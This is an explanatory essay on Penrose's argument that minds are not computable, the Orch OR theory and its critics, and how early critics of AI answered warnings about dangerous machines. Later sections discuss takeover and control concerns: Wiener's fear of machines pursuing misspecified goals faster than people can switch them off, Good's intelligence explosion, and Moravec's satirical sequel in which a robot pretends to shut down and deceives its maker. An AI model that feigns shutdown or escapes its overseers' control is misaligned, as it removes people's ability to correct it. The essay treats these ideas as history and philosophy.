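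The claim that known physics is computable is well supported but unproven. In the abstract of a talk, *AI, Consciousness, Computation, and Physical Law* (2019), Penrose cited the gravitational waves detected from distant black holes, which match precise calculations from Einstein's theory. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) points out that uncomputable brain processes would not strictly require new physics, because much about the existing laws is still unsettled. Penrose looked for a source of uncomputability in the existing theories and didn't find one.

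### Four positions on mind and computation

In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose sorts opinions about consciousness into four positions:

- **A:** All thinking is computation, and carrying out the right computation is enough to produce conscious awareness.
- **B:** The brain's physical activity produces awareness. A computer could simulate that activity, but the simulation would not be aware.
- **C:** The brain's physical activity produces awareness, and no computer can even simulate that activity properly.
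- **D:** Science cannot explain awareness at all, whether in physical terms, computational terms or any others.

Penrose holds C. In an earlier summary of his views, Penrose (1990) named the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as a supporter of the view Penrose later called A, and Searle as a supporter of B.

Unlike A and B, position C as Penrose understands it predicts that no computer will ever behave quite like a person. He expected sensitive enough questioning to eventually expose any computer, because it would lack understanding. In 1990 he guessed that, at least in the foreseeable future, no ordinary computer would properly pass Turing's test, in which an interrogator tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation. In his reply to the reviewers, Penrose gave the example of a set of chess problems designed by William Hartston and David Norwood. Some were meant to be easy for people and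 hard for computers, and others the other way round. The results separated people from computers almost completely.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin doubted that behaviour could ever settle the matter. In his reply to Maudlin's review, *Between The Motion And The Act* (1995), Penrose recounts the objection that everything a person says and does in a lifetime is finite, so some program would produce exactly that output, if only by looking up each response in an enormous table. Penrose answered that the table would have to be exponentially larger than anything in the person's head, and that whoever filled it in would need the understanding that the computer was supposed to do without. He also complained that by Maudlin's standard no observations could support any physical theory, because every set of observations is finite.

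Penrose's complaint is fair, but Maudlin's point still limits what position C can predict. Every finite stretch of behaviour is computable, so observers could only find that programs of a reasonable size keep failing where people succeed. They would find the same thing if suitable programs existed but were very hard to write.

Searle (1995) raised a different objection in *The Mystery of Consciousness*, his review of Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind*. He argued that even if no computer could simulate consciousness, it would not follow that no computer could simulate the brain processes that cause it. This objection works if "consciousness" means inner experience, but not against Penrose's claims about mathematicians' abilities, because a complete simulation of a mathematician's brain and body would also reproduce everything the mathematician writes down.

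### Why quantum physics is not enough

A physical law can be uncomputable without being random or mysterious. Penrose (1996), in *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients*, explains this with Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to decide whether a given algebraic equation has a solution in whole numbers. The equation x² + y² = 25 has one (3 and 4), and x² + y² = 7 has none. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm gives the right answer for every such equation. A toy universe could consist of a single lamp that, at each tick of a clock, shines green if the next equation on a standard list has a solution and red if it doesn't. The laws of this universe would fix its whole future, but no computer could predict it.

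Nothing in ordinary quantum mechanics works like the lamp. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several alternatives such as being in two places at once. Quantum computers use superpositions to work on many alternatives together, which makes them much faster at certain tasks. An ordinary computer can get the same results by keeping track of one number for each alternative. The list doubles in length with each added quantum bit, so simulating fifty quantum bits takes about a thousand trillion numbers. Simulating a large quantum computer is therefore intractable, but a Turing machine could always do it because it has unlimited time and memory. Penrose agrees that quantum computers do nothing uncomputable, and he doesn't think the brain is exactly a quantum computer.

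Quantum mechanics also involves chance. When someone measures a system in a superposition, they find only one of the alternatives, and the theory gives the probability of each. Physicists call this the collapse of the quantum state. No program can generate a truly random sequence on its own, but a program with a source of random numbers can reproduce the statistics. Randomness also wouldn't account for the ability Penrose wants to explain, since tossing coins doesn't help anyone recognise mathematical truths.

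Penrose therefore looks for uncomputable physics in the collapse itself. A quantum state changes smoothly between measurements, following Schrödinger's equation, and collapses abruptly when someone measures it. Penrose thinks that these two rules are inconsistent and that a better theory will replace both. He proposes that the outcome of a collapse, which physicists now treat as random, follows an uncomputable law. In the Nautilus interview *Roger Penrose On Why Consciousness Does Not Compute* (2017), he said that the brain must be using quantum mechanics at the point "where it goes wrong".

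### How the Penrose-Hameroff theory works

In *The Emperor's New Mind*, Penrose suggested that such collapses might play a part in the continual changes in the brain's structure, which he compared to the growth of crystals. Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, read the book and wrote to Penrose suggesting microtubules. The two developed a theory in the mid-1990s that they call "orchestrated objective reduction", or Orch OR. Hameroff and Penrose (2014), in *Consciousness in the universe*, give a long review of it. The main steps are these:

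1. Microtubules are hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape. They consist of a protein called tubulin, and each neuron contains about a billion tubulins.
2. A tubulin can be in either of two electrical states, which could represent 0 and 1. Neighbouring tubulins affect each other, so patterns of states could spread along the tube and carry out a computation. So far this is ordinary computing on a very small scale.
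3. A tubulin can also be in a superposition of its two states, and large numbers of tubulins in many neurons can share a single quantum state.
4. The alternatives in the superposition have their mass in slightly different places. In Einstein's theory mass curves space and time, so there is now a superposition of two slightly different shapes of space-time. Penrose argues that this is unstable and collapses by itself, without any measurement.
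5. The collapse leaves each tubulin in a definite state, and the resulting pattern influences the neurons' connections and firing. Hameroff and Penrose identify each such collapse with a moment of consciousness.

A simple formula gives the time before collapse:

τ ≈ ħ / E_G

Here τ is the average lifetime of the superposition and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. It is roughly the energy needed to pull one arrangement away from the other against their gravitational attraction, if both existed at once. A larger mass gives a larger E_G and a faster collapse.

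Hameroff and Penrose considered three ways a tubulin's mass might shift. The whole protein might move by a tenth of its radius, or each atomic nucleus, or each proton and neutron, might move by its own width. Shifting the nuclei gives the largest energy and the fastest collapse. On this assumption, a single tubulin would take about sixteen years to collapse, a billion in a shared superposition would take about half a second, and twenty billion would take 25 milliseconds. A collapse every 25 milliseconds would allow forty conscious moments a second, which would match a well-known rhythm in the brain's electrical activity.

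The formula gives the timing of a collapse but not which alternative survives, and it is the outcome, not the timing, that Penrose proposes is uncomputable. He made this clear after Maudlin had taken him to mean the timing. His case for it is weak. The Hungarian physicist Lajos Diósi had independently proposed a very similar theory of gravitational collapse in which the outcomes are purely random. Penrose saw no conflict between the two, and described his own reasons for expecting uncomputable outcomes as "admittedly far from conclusive". So even if every step above is correct, a computer with a source of random numbers might be able to simulate everything in the brain.

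Penrose also noticed that his argument requires more than an uncomputable law. Gödel's style of reasoning applies to oracle machines, which are Turing machines that can look up the answer to any instance of the halting problem. It also applies to stronger machines that can look up whether oracle machines halt. If the reasoning shows that people are not Turing machines, it also shows that they are not any of these machines, and Penrose concluded that the missing physics must go beyond them all. It seems at least as reasonable to conclude that the argument proves too much, since it would count against almost any precise theory of how people reason.

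The computer scientist Scott Aaronson sees no reason to think that brains can compute anything that Turing machines cannot. He adds in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that he has never understood how such an ability would help explain why conscious experience exists.

### Whether a superposition could survive in the brain

A superposition lasts only while the surroundings carry away no information about which alternative is the case. When a stray molecule bounces off a particle that is in two places at once, the molecule's path afterwards depends on where the particle was, and the superposition is lost for all practical purposes. This is called decoherence. Many quantum computers run close to absolute zero to limit it, whereas the brain is warm, wet and crowded, which speeds it up.

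In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999), the physicist Max Tegmark calculated how quickly decoherence would occur in the brain. He first considered a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing. Firing moves about a million sodium ions across the cell membrane, so all of them would have to be on both sides at once. Collisions with other ions or water molecules would destroy the superposition within about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. For an electrical disturbance travelling along a microtubule, he estimated that a superposition would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Speech, thought and movement take between a hundredth of a second and a second, so either superposition would be gone at least ten billion times too early. If this is right, the brain is classical as far as thinking is concerned, and Orch OR cannot work.

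Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, replied in 2002. They agreed about firing neurons, which play no part in their theory as superpositions, but argued that Tegmark had used the wrong model of microtubules. The disagreement is easiest to see in his formula for the decoherence time, which in their notation is:

τ ≈ 4πε₀a³√(mkT) / (Nq²s)

The superposition involves N electric charges of size q, and s is the distance between their two alternative positions. A nearby ion of mass m is at distance a, T is the temperature, and k and ε₀ are physical constants. Tegmark assumed that s was at least the width of a microtubule, 24 nanometres. Hagan and colleagues used the separation in Orch OR, where the nuclei move only by about their own width, some ten million times less. A smaller s gives a longer decoherence time. They also treated tubulin as an electric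 dipole, with positive and negative charges that partly cancel, whereas Tegmark had added up charges. These changes gave a decoherence time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds.

That is still hundreds of times shorter than the 25 milliseconds that forty conscious moments a second would require. To close the gap, they suggested that gel-like phases of actin, another protein in the cell, might order the water around the microtubules and shield them, which could extend the time to 10 to 100 milliseconds. They also objected that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions last longer as the temperature rises, when the opposite should happen. Two years later, Luiz Pinguelli Rosa and Jean Faber reported in *Quantum Models of Mind* that this criticism contained a mistake about the temperature range.

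Hagan and colleagues were right that Tegmark had not analysed the theory as Hameroff and Penrose stated it, but their own figures are also calculations, and the longest durations depend on shielding that nobody has shown to work. The theory has also changed since. Hagan and colleagues described superpositions of tubulin's shape, but by 2014 Hameroff and Penrose had dropped changes of shape and relied only on tubulin's electrical states. If the 2002 figures are correct, quantum states could last long enough to matter, but it would still be an open question whether they exist in the brain and whether they affect thought.

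Tegmark also had an objection that doesn't depend on microtubules. If different patterns of neural firing correspond to different conscious experiences, any quantum process in the brain has to interact with neurons to affect experience. Neurons decohere almost at once, so the quantum process would too. This is a difficulty for a theory that needs one quantum state to extend over thousands of neurons. In 1996 Penrose wrote that it was "a fundamental problem" to see how quantum coherence could cross the gaps between neurons.

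### What the experiments have tested

Physicists have tested the idea of gravitational collapse. In Diósi's version, collapses constantly give charged particles tiny random kicks, which should make ordinary matter emit faint radiation. Sandro Donadi and colleagues looked for it with a germanium detector in the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, under about 1,400 metres of rock that blocks most cosmic rays. In 2021 they reported no sign of the radiation, which ruled out the simplest form of Diósi's model.

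In 2022, Maaneli Derakhshani, Diósi and colleagues worked out what the result meant for Orch OR. They concluded that it excludes the version in which atomic nuclei separate by their own width, which produces the convenient collapse times. A version in which the whole protein shifts slightly remained possible, but it would require superpositions far larger and longer-lasting than any physicists have produced in a laboratory. This is the most serious experimental evidence against the theory so far, but it isn't a complete refutation, because Penrose never specified the detailed process that causes the radiation in Diósi's model.

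Other experiments have tested whether microtubules are involved in consciousness. Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland, among others, objected early on that the gout drug colchicine breaks up microtubules but leaves patients fully conscious. Penrose replied that very little of the drug gets from the blood into the brain, and that most microtubules in neurons are unusually stable and resist it. Animals that received the drug directly into the brain did develop a kind of dementia. These points answer the objection but don't support Orch OR, since damaging a cell's internal skeleton would probably impair the brain on any theory.

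Anaesthetics provide a more direct test, because they remove consciousness while leaving much of the brain's other activity intact. Times Higher Education's *Does consciousness emerge from quantum processes?* objected that the evidence pointed to anaesthetics acting on proteins in the cell membrane, not on microtubules. In 2024, Sana Khan and colleagues tested whether microtubules are involved by giving rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, before anaesthetising them with isoflurane. The rats took about 69 seconds longer on average to lose consciousness. If this holds up in larger studies, it would suggest that isoflurane acts partly through microtubules. It wouldn't show that the effect is quantum, because microtubules also transport materials around the cell and could influence neurons in classical ways.

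According to Nautilus, scientists in Japan reported in 2013 that they had detected vibrations in microtubules, which Penrose and Hameroff took as evidence that the brain is not too warm for delicate quantum activity. In 2023 Aarat Kalra and colleagues found that energy from ultraviolet light travels further through microtubules than they had expected, about 6.6 nanometres, and that two anaesthetics reduced the effect. But such light-driven excitations last only a few billionths of a second. The results make quantum effects in microtubules more believable, but Orch OR needs effects that are much larger and last much longer.

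None of this work tests whether anything in the brain is uncomputable, and Penrose accepts that no experiment could do so directly. He compares the question with determinism. Physicists cannot observe that planets move deterministically, but they can confirm Newton's theory in other ways and then show mathematically that the theory is deterministic. A confirmed theory of collapse could settle the question of computability in the same way. But nobody has yet written down a theory of collapse with uncomputable outcomes.

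### An artificial mind that is not a program

If Penrose is right about all of this, no program on an ordinary computer could do everything a human mind does. But uncomputability is a limit on programs, so it applies to an artefact only if all the artefact does is run a program. In 1990 Penrose wrote that a properly intelligent device would have to be conscious and to "harness the very nonalgorithmic physics" that the brain uses. He preferred not to call such a device a machine, and he thought that we completely lack the knowledge to build one, though he did not argue that we always will.

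Penrose's account of how brains came to use uncomputable physics makes it hard to argue that machines never could. He holds that the uncomputable ingredient is present throughout nature and that natural selection made use of it. If evolution could do this with proteins, engineers who understood the physics might manage it too, with proteins or something else. They might not need to build a whole mind out of such parts, since an ordinary computer could handle most problems and pass on only those that require the special component. Penrose says that a computer could do a lot of what the brain does.

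Such a device, unlike software, might be impossible to copy. Quantum mechanics does not allow an unknown quantum state to be copied while leaving the original intact. If a mind depended on its exact quantum state, people could build it but could not duplicate it or keep a backup.

Lucas, too, allowed for an artificial mind, perhaps one made of silicon. In his 1996 talk he quotes Thomas Breuel's explanation that AI researchers treat brains as computers because nobody knows of any physical process that could make a device more powerful than a Turing machine. This makes it hard for a materialist to deny that artificial minds are possible. If no such process exists, brains don't use one, and some program could in principle match what they do. If one exists, it is part of nature, and engineers may learn to use it.

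## How did early critics of AI answer warnings about dangerous machines?

Warnings about intelligent machines are older than Lucas's argument that no machine can match the mind, and at first the warnings and the argument had little to do with each other. Lucas wrote nothing about machines being dangerous. The engineer Arthur Samuel, who published a rebuttal of one famous warning, spent much of his career getting computers to do things that take intelligence. Among the well-known critics of the period, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus came closest, in a single sentence, to dismissing such warnings on the grounds that human intelligence is special.

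### The warnings

In one of his two 1951 talks on the subject, a lecture in Manchester, Turing supposed that thinking machines already existed. Because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, he expected that "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes his conclusion that we should expect the machines to take control at some stage. Turing mentioned Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose characters destroy their machines for fear that machines will one day rule them.

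In the other talk, a BBC radio broadcast, Turing said that even if people kept the machines subservient, for example by cutting their power at critical times, the human species would "feel greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). He thought this danger was remote but still a reason for anxiety. He added that speakers on the subject usually offered "a grain of comfort" by naming some human characteristic that no machine could ever imitate. He could not offer any such comfort because he believed no such limits existed.

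Turing had noticed people answering this anxiety with claims of impossibility ten years before Lucas's paper came out. His 1950 paper described a cruder version, the "heads in the sand" objection: it would be dreadful if machines could think, so let us hope and believe that they can't. He thought people who felt this way needed consolation more than refutation.

Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician, gave a more detailed warning. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations and so become both effective and dangerous. His main example was a program that played checkers on IBM computers. A simple checkers program scores each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as the number of pieces and their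 mobility, then plays the highest-scoring move. A learning program also stops from time to time to review past games, and changes the weights to those that best match the games won. After ten to twenty hours of this, the program could beat the person who had written it.

Wiener accepted that people might in principle be able to understand any machine they built, but he worried that they would not understand it in time. To stop a machine before it does harm, a person needs both a switch and enough information to know when to use it. He compared lacking that information to ataxia, in which patients with healthy muscles cannot stand because they can't feel the position of their legs. If a machine works much faster than we can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

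Wiener also worried about the goals that people give to machines. A program that maximises a bottle factory's production may make so many unsaleable bottles that the owner goes bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learns to fight nuclear war would have to practise on war games, because there would be too few real wars to learn from. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points even though the country does not survive. He concluded that people should make sure the goal they give a machine is "the purpose which we really desire".

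None of this requires a machine that is more intelligent than people. Wiener thought the brain would remain better at some level for a long time. When U.S. News & World Report asked him in an interview, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, whether computers might someday get the upper hand, he said there was definitely such a danger if people did not take a realistic attitude. He attributed the danger mainly to intellectual laziness.

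The warning from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, was about superintelligence, however. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity (quoted on organism.earth). Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he expected the first such machine to consist largely of artificial neural circuits and thought that machines would design all its successors. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first one before 2000.

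Good's paper was mostly hopeful. It opens by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. Good called this machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo notes that people who quote the passage almost always leave out this condition and the opening sentence. According to Muehlhauser's timeline, Good had already described an intelligence explosion in 1959 and named utopia and the extermination of the human race as the possible outcomes.

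### Samuel's reply: a machine has no will

Samuel replied to Wiener in *Science* in September 1960, in an article that he called a refutation. He worked at IBM, and he had written the checkers program that Wiener used as his main example. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the central passage, which makes three points:

1. A machine is not a genie and has no will. Unless it malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that nobody has put in.
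2. Any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from those, following rules that the programmer has specified.
3. Anyone who disagrees must believe in magic, or else believe that the human will is an illusion and that people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's.

Samuel's argument is about where a machine's purposes come from. It doesn't identify any task that people can do and programs can't, so it doesn't depend on the mind being uncomputable. If Samuel is right, a computer could match people at everything and still have only the intentions its programmers gave it.

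Ada Lovelace had made a similar point in 1843 about Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine, which she thought could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied in 1950 that machines often took him by surprise. Wiener had also rejected the argument before Samuel used it. He complained that people concluded from "nothing can come out of the machine which has not been put into it" that a machine must always remain under human control, and then made light of the danger.

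Wiener was right that the conclusion doesn't follow. Every move the checkers program made followed from its rules and the games it had learned from, but Samuel could not have listed those moves in advance, and he lost to it. Burck (1964) offered readers of *Fortune* the same reassurance in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, writing that a computer's conclusions are "the logical consequences of the data and program fed into it". That is true, but theorems are also the logical consequences of axioms, and discovering a theorem can take people centuries.

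In his second point, Samuel also concedes most of what Wiener needed. In the bottle factory, a human being supplies the purpose of producing as many bottles as possible. By following its rules, the machine derives a subsidiary intention to carry on after demand has collapsed. The owner goes bankrupt even though the machine has no will of its own. Samuel answers the fear that machines will come to want power for themselves, as in Butler's novel, and Wiener had invited that answer by citing Butler with approval. But Samuel doesn't answer the fear that machines will pursue badly chosen purposes too quickly for anyone to intervene.

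The third point comes closest to the debate about mechanism. Many mechanists would accept that human actions are mechanical in the relevant sense but deny that this makes the will an illusion. They could then say that people also get their purposes from sources such as genes and upbringing, and that this doesn't make them harmless.

Samuel did not change his mind, and Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, commented on a more cheerful paper from 1952, in which Wiener had himself argued from the limits of computers. Wiener thought then that computers were so much less complex than brains that they threatened people only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", without any independent will. Samuel observed that engineers were now about to put a million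 circuit elements on a chip one centimetre square, and that Wiener had mistaken the difficult for the impossible.

But he also described Wiener's later concern with the dangers of automation as "almost paranoid". He thought the fears had proved largely unjustified, since computers had contributed so much to human progress. This new argument, based on the record so far, was reasonable for the computers of 1981, but it has little bearing on Good's ultraintelligent machine, because nobody had built one.

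### Lucas was defending free will

Lucas's 1961 paper came out a few months after this exchange. It doesn't discuss danger or use the word "dignity", and it ends with a conclusion about freedom. Lucas wrote that philosophers since Newton had feared that a scientific view of human beings would force them to regard people as automata instead of "autonomous moral agents". He thought this fear would lose perhaps its most compelling support if mechanism were false, though he acknowledged that many other arguments against free will remained. He set no limits to research on the brain, and expected mechanical models of the mind to be illuminating but never complete.

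He did not deny that people could build a machine to simulate *any* piece of mind-like behaviour they chose, only that one machine could simulate *every* piece. His argument therefore does not rule out the kinds of behaviour that worry people, such as planning an attack or deceiving an opponent. A machine could do both without being able to recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence.

Lucas even described the kind of machine that Wiener and Good worried about. He imagined a complex artefact that would be "no longer entirely predictable and entirely docile" and would do intelligent things that nobody had programmed into it. He would have called it a new mind rather than a machine, so his conclusion about what machines cannot do doesn't apply to it, and the new name doesn't make it any safer. Searle's 1980 argument that running a program is not enough for understanding also wasn't a reply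 to warnings about danger.

Good published his paper on the ultraintelligent machine in 1965 and rejected Lucas's argument in 1967. Someone who thinks a program could do everything a mind does has a reason to ask what happens when a program does it better. Turing likewise answered the mathematical objection and expected machines to take control. But Samuel was just as optimistic about what computers would achieve and saw no threat in it, so people could believe in machine intelligence without accepting the warnings.

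### Dreyfus: skill does not consist of rules

Dreyfus attacked AI research on different grounds. In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, he compared AI with alchemy, arguing that early successes had encouraged people to continue with a method that could never reach its goal. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) developed this criticism into a general account of human intelligence, drawing on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty.

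The programs of the time worked by applying explicit rules to explicit facts. Dreyfus argued that this could not produce ordinary intelligence, because rules don't determine when they apply:

1. Suppose that a program has to interpret a remark about a knife. The right interpretation depends on whether the setting is a kitchen, an operating theatre or a fight.
2. The program therefore needs a rule for recognising the setting.
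3. It has to recognise the setting from particular features, but which features matter, and what they mean, depends on some wider setting.
4. So it needs another rule to recognise the wider setting, and so on without end.

The programmer could stop this regress by finding facts that mean the same thing in every situation. Some animals seem to have these. In Dreyfus's example, a male stickleback always takes the red spot on a female as a sign that it is time to mate. He thought adult humans have nothing comparable, and that they avoid the regress because they are always in some situation already and carry their sense of it over from the moment before.

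What matters to people in a situation depends on their needs, and he argued that nobody could write those needs down as a list of goals either. A man who falls in love finds that he needs a specific woman. He didn't need that specific woman before he met her, though afterwards he feels that something had been missing all along. If people discover what they need only when they get it, a programmer can't specify it beforehand.

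Dreyfus did not think that all intelligent activity was like this. He divided it into four areas:

| Area | Examples | What he expected of computers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Memorising nonsense syllables, looking up words in a dictionary | Programmable |
| Simple formal problems | Logic, tic-tac-toe | Programmable, and AI's only unqualified success |
| Complex formal problems | Chess, go | Programmable in principle, but with too many possibilities to search through, so that programs need shortcuts |
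| Everyday activity without strict rules | Understanding ordinary language, guessing riddles | Digital techniques could not directly reproduce what adults do |

His evidence for this included researchers' failure to produce a chess champion, prove interesting theorems or translate languages. Programs have since done all three, which counts against his claim that computers were close to the limit of what they could do. It doesn't refute his analysis of rules, because the most successful recent programs learn from enormous numbers of examples, and he observed that people usually teach everyday skills through examples.

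Dreyfus's argument also differs from the Gödelian one. He argued that people's practical understanding cannot be put into explicit rules, but he didn't identify a mathematical function that people can compute and Turing machines can't. At one point he limited his claim to "presently conceivable techniques". He left open whether a computer could start like a child and learn its way to intelligence, though he doubted it. He thought artificial beings might eventually deal with the everyday world if they had bodies and were not digital computers. He also knew that a digital computer can simulate a non-digital device whenever a precise mathematical function describes how the device's output depends on its input, but he thought this made AI researchers more confident than it should have.

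The debate that followed was mostly about whether AI could work. Seymour Papert, a leader of AI research at MIT, wrote a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, in which he discussed chess, the problem of context and whether anyone had hidden AI's difficulties.

Dreyfus's remark about danger comes at the end of a chapter on human needs. He argues that human nature has no fixed form, that cultural revolutions such as the rise of Greek philosophy or Christianity have changed it, and that it might be about to change again. He thinks machines cannot become like people, but people may gradually become like machines if they come to think of themselves as digital devices. He concludes that our risk is "not the advent of super-intelligent computers, but of subintelligent human ...".

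Dreyfus dismisses superintelligence on the grounds that computers cannot have human intelligence. Property X in the general form of the dismissal is here the ability to grasp what matters in a situation. Danger more plausibly requires this ability than the ability to recognise Gödel sentences, because a machine that couldn't tell what was relevant would be bad at carrying out plans in the real world. But Dreyfus draws a conclusion about superintelligent computers in general from an argument that covers only digital computers that work by explicit rules.

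Dreyfus also does not answer Wiener. He quotes the physicist Satosi Watanabe's observation that "a man has values while a machine has objectives". Dreyfus disliked the word "values" but agreed that the difference was important. Wiener's bottle factory goes wrong because its machine pursues a fixed objective with no sense of the wider situation. If Dreyfus was right about computers, that would be a reason not to put them in charge of anything important.

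In 1988 Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, wrote that neural networks, which learn from examples without explicit rules, avoided his original objection to rule-based programs. The brothers still doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared human needs and had a body like ours.

### Weizenbaum: some tasks should not be given to computers

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, asked what computers *ought* to do. In the mid-1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements into questions. People's reactions disturbed him. His secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it, and some psychiatrists thought such programs could eventually treat patients.

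In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum set no upper limit on computer intelligence, but he thought it would always be alien to human concerns because a computer would not have had a human body or childhood. His main argument was that computers should not do some tasks even if they could. These included anything that requires wisdom, as well as work such as a judge's or a psychiatrist's, which depends on respect and understanding between people. When the AI pioneer John McCarthy asked what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer, Weizenbaum called the question obscene. In his review of the book, McCarthy complained that its moralising was both vehement and vague.

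Weizenbaum thought Wiener's warning had already come true, because many large programs had been written by so many people over so many years that nobody understood them any longer, yet institutions still relied on their results. He worried about what people would hand over to such systems, and Dreyfus about how imitating them would change people. Dreyfus's case weakens whenever a computer does something he thought it could not do, but Weizenbaum's objection to a computer judge did not depend on how well it judged.

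## How were these arguments used against fears of superintelligence, and does the inference hold?

Dreyfus dismissed superintelligent computers in a single sentence. Later writers used the claim that minds are not computers as a direct answer to people who forecast or feared machine superiority, a group that by 2014 included the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Those who made this argument disagreed about what computers lack. Penrose thought it was an insight that no program can reproduce, and Searle thought it was consciousness. Most also admitted that mindless computers could be dangerous in some other way, which makes it harder to argue that danger requires a mind.

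### Penrose: computers will stay subservient

Hans Moravec, who directed a robotics laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that robots would match people in about forty years. He reasoned that computers could already do the work of a human retina, scaled up the computing power this took to estimate what the whole brain would need, and used the past growth of computer power to project when computers would reach that level. Moravec welcomed the prospect. He imagined a robot surgeon moving a patient's mind into a computer, one layer of brain tissue at a time.

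Penrose reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books in February 1990. He wrote that if all human thought is computation, computers will almost inevitably "become our masters". But if our minds go beyond computation, he wrote, "we may expect that computers will always remain subservient", with people supplying society's guidance and motivation. He held the second view because he thought computers could never achieve genuine understanding, insight or intelligence. He did not argue separately that a machine would need these abilities to take control.

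Two other passages in the same review suggest that it might not. In the first, Penrose considered Searle's view that a computer could simulate a brain without being conscious. He saw that if Searle were right, computers would still overtake people and the planet would end up "ruled by insentient robots". So he didn't think a lack of consciousness alone would keep machines subservient. His reassurance depends on the stronger claim that no computer can even *behave* as a conscious person does.

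The second passage is about computer viruses. Moravec had speculated that viruses might mutate and evolve by natural selection, outside human control. Penrose found Moravec's calmness about this alarming, and thought it almost inconceivable that anyone could ever trust such a process. But computer viruses have no insight, so if evolving viruses could escape human control, a program can be dangerous without the uncomputable ingredient.

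Penrose returned to forecasts of robot superiority in the first chapter of *Shadows of the Mind*. In an interview about the book, he denied that he was defending the idea that humans are special. He said he had no objection to computers taking over the world, but thought the idea was "unreal". Patel (1995), in *The ascendancy of man*, also records a reason that might connect understanding with control. Computers can do many things that people can't, but Penrose argued that it takes understanding to know what a computation means and what it is for.

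That is a good reason to think that a computation is useful to people only if someone understands it, but a weaker reason to think that it has no effect otherwise. An autopilot has no understanding of what altitude is for, but its calculations move the aircraft because engineers have connected them to the controls.

### Moravec's robots

*Shadows of the Mind* includes a dialogue in which a robot mathematician goes mad and its human maker shuts it down. Moravec (1995), *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains*, reviews the book by writing a sequel to that dialogue. In the sequel, the robot has only pretended to shut down, and the human turns out to be Penrose in a mask. The robots have been keeping him young, and his birthday is their biggest holiday. They are grateful because he gave the best possible defence of human superiority, and when it failed, everyone accepted that superhuman machines were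 coming.

The robot also makes two serious arguments. First, the Gödel sentence that was supposed to defeat it belongs to the system that a whole society of robots uses to certify proofs. A single robot with its own system can certify that sentence as easily as Penrose can. Second, Penrose has only named the sentence. The program behind it has grown through decades of machine learning and is too long for him to read in a lifetime, and its Gödel sentence is even longer.

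Moravec also suggested how a machine might have something like intuition. In the 1950s, Herbert Gelernter wrote a program that proved geometry theorems. Before trying to prove a statement, the program drew a numerical diagram, measured whether the statement held there, and discarded the statement if it didn't. Rounding errors sometimes made equal lengths come out unequal, so the diagrams contradicted one another, but they still made the program much better at finding proofs. Moravec thought that human intuition was a far more elaborate mechanism of the same sort, powerful but not always consistent.

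Penrose complained, correctly, that Moravec had not addressed his main new argument, which begins "Suppose that I am F". But neither of them discussed whether a machine would have to win this argument before it could take over. In Moravec's story, machines gradually replace people at work by becoming better at it, while Penrose is still preparing a 25,000-page rebuttal. The story is a joke, but it describes a way people could lose control without ever settling whether machines understand anything.

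### Searle's Chinese room

According to Bishop's *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* (2021), Searle devised his best-known argument before visiting Yale's AI laboratory in the late 1970s. Researchers there had written programs that answered questions about simple stories. Given the story of Jack and Jill, a program could answer that Jack went up the hill to fetch a pail of water. The researchers claimed that it understood the story.

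Searle imagines himself locked in a room with stacks of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rule book in English. The rules tell him how to match Chinese symbols by their shapes, and which symbols to pass out in response to those that come in. He doesn't know that the incoming symbols are questions about a story and the symbols he passes out are answers. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, so if the people outside send in a joke, he may respond correctly without finding it funny.

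A computer running the same program does only what Searle does in the room. If he doesn't come to understand Chinese by following the rules, he argues, neither does the computer. The general argument is:

1. Programs are purely formal. They manipulate symbols by shape, which Searle calls syntax.
2. Minds have contents. Thoughts are about things, which Searle calls semantics.
3. Syntax is not enough for semantics.
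4. So running a program is not enough to have a mind.

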